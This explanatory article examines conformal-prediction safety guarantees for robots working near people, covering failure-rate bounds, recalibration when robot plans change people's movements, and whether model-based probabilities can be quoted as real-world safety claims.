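Most misses are harmless because the arm is somewhere else. To find out how often they would be dangerous, Thumm and colleagues replayed the roughly 430 failed forecasts at random positions around a simulated arm, 265 billion times in all. The target was fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the limit for performance level d, a safety rating that makers of collaborative robots commonly aim for.

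| Human region used for the safety check | Median volume | Simulated contacts | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any movement at up to 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 0 | $1.6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Forecast with conformal calibration | 0.090 m³ | 4 | $9.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Same forecast, size from a Gaussian formula | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | $1.6\times10^{-2}$ |

The calibrated system narrowly meets the target, at 99.999% confidence, and its regions are 7.6 times smaller than the standard worst-case method's. The last two rows use the same forecasts, so they have the same average error, but their failure bounds differ by a factor of about 17,000.

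Thumm and colleagues trained the forecaster on five people, calibrated it on half of the recordings of a sixth and tested it on a seventh. The 265 billion replays vary where the seventh person stands, but not who the person is or how they move, so the confidence level doesn't cover other people or other movements. The researchers also excluded test movements faster than 2 metres per second. The simulation assumes somebody is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour, and the replayed person can't react to the arm.

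Thumm and colleagues call the result necessary but not sufficient for performance level d, which also requires suitable hardware and protection against software faults. In their trials, a real robot arm always stopped before the operator could reach it, but they don't give the number of trials.

### When a new plan changes the data

Calibration recordings show how people moved around the robot's old plan. If the robot changes its plan, people may move differently, in which case the new errors are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The size of the region affects the plan, the plan affects the person, and the person's movements determine how large the region must be.

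In one simulation, a pedestrian moves away from a car, but the forecaster ignores this reaction. The prediction region was supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path 90% of the time. With only one calibration, coverage fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each change of plan, without an extra margin, also gave almost no coverage in the early rounds. The pedestrian was moving away from the car, so leaving the region didn't necessarily put them in danger, but the 90% guarantee no longer held.

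Their solution adds a margin for the largest reaction that a change of plan could cause. Let $r$ be the current radius, $q$ the radius that the latest recordings support, and $\kappa$ a bound on how strongly a change in the radius feeds back through the plan into the person's path. If $q$ is smaller than $r$ and $\kappa$ is below 1, the next radius is

$$r_{\text{new}}=\frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

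With a current radius of 2 metres, a supported radius of 0.8 metres and $\kappa=0.25$, the robot may shrink the region to 1.04 metres but not directly to 0.8. In the simulation, this limit kept coverage at its target while the region shrank.

The method needs many encounters (the car simulation used 1,000 for each plan) and a reliable value of $\kappa$. The speed effect in the CrowdBot recordings is a first hint of how strongly people react, but it is an average, and $\kappa$ has to cover the strongest reaction.

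Huang and colleagues instead have the robot make a plan, simulate people responding to it, calibrate the region on the simulated movements and plan again. In 100 test runs with ten pedestrians, coverage was 0.93, compared with 0.85 when the region was calibrated on people walking without a robot. Both values exceed the 0.75 that the method was meant to guarantee, and the robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs instead of 99%, so the experiment shows no gain in safety. The same rules controlled the pedestrians in calibration and testing, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't show what happens when real people react differently.

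The study's formal bound is also weak. For $N$ people, $T$ forecast steps and a miss rate of $\alpha$, the probability of staying clear of everyone is at least $1-\alpha NT$. With the study's miss rate of 5%, ten people and five steps, the bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing.

A robot can also adjust its region continually, making it larger after misses and smaller after successes. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, prove that the share of time steps with too little clearance is at most

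$$\delta+r_T+\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}(B_{k+1}+N_k),$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen miss rate, $B_{k+1}$ is 1 if the robot fails to track a relevant pedestrian, and $N_k$ is 1 if it can't certify any action, including braking. The remaining term $r_T$ approaches zero, but very slowly. If the constant that controls it is 1, it is still about 0.11 after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces $r_T$, but it also makes the region infinite after fewer misses, and then the robot can't certify any action. Even a low long-run average would allow all the violations to happen on one crowded afternoon.

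*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a policy with acceptable risk to limit how far a new policy may depart from it. The guarantee applies to the new policy as long as the robot's operating conditions stay stable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares other methods and notes that some establish only that repeated calibration converges, without guaranteeing coverage after each update.

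### The case for and against model-relative guarantees

A guarantee about the model can be useful even when some of the five conditions fail. If the modelled person walks in circles or gets stuck at the edge of the map, the model is faulty no matter who uses the walkway. Comparing two plans also requires a less accurate model than predicting a collision rate. If real people step sideways three times as often as the model predicts, both plans become riskier, but the one that keeps more distance will probably still be safer.

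The comparison between two plans fails if one depends more heavily on a doubtful assumption, such as that people will step aside. Engineers can test for this by checking both plans against a separate model of each recorded person, first assuming that people ignore the robot and then that they avoid it. A plan that is better in every check is a reasonable choice even if none of the computed probabilities is accurate.

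The objection is that people will read the probability as a fact about the world. Someone can easily quote a figure such as 99% in a safety case or an advertisement and leave out the conditions stated in the technical paper. The exact calculation makes this worse because it suggests a certainty that recordings of 25 students can't provide. Developers may also see less need for trials with real people once a proof exists, although whether the proof applies to real people depends on what those trials would show.

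How serious the objection is depends on how the developer uses the number. An engineering team can use it to guide the design without taking it literally. A public claim needs at least a comparison with people whose data the developer didn't use to fit the model and another with people who met the robot. Thumm and colleagues set a good example by stating the test conditions in the same sentence as their failure rate. Junges and colleagues report neither comparison for their walking games, so a developer can use their probabilities to choose between strategies but not to tell a pedestrian how safe the robot is.
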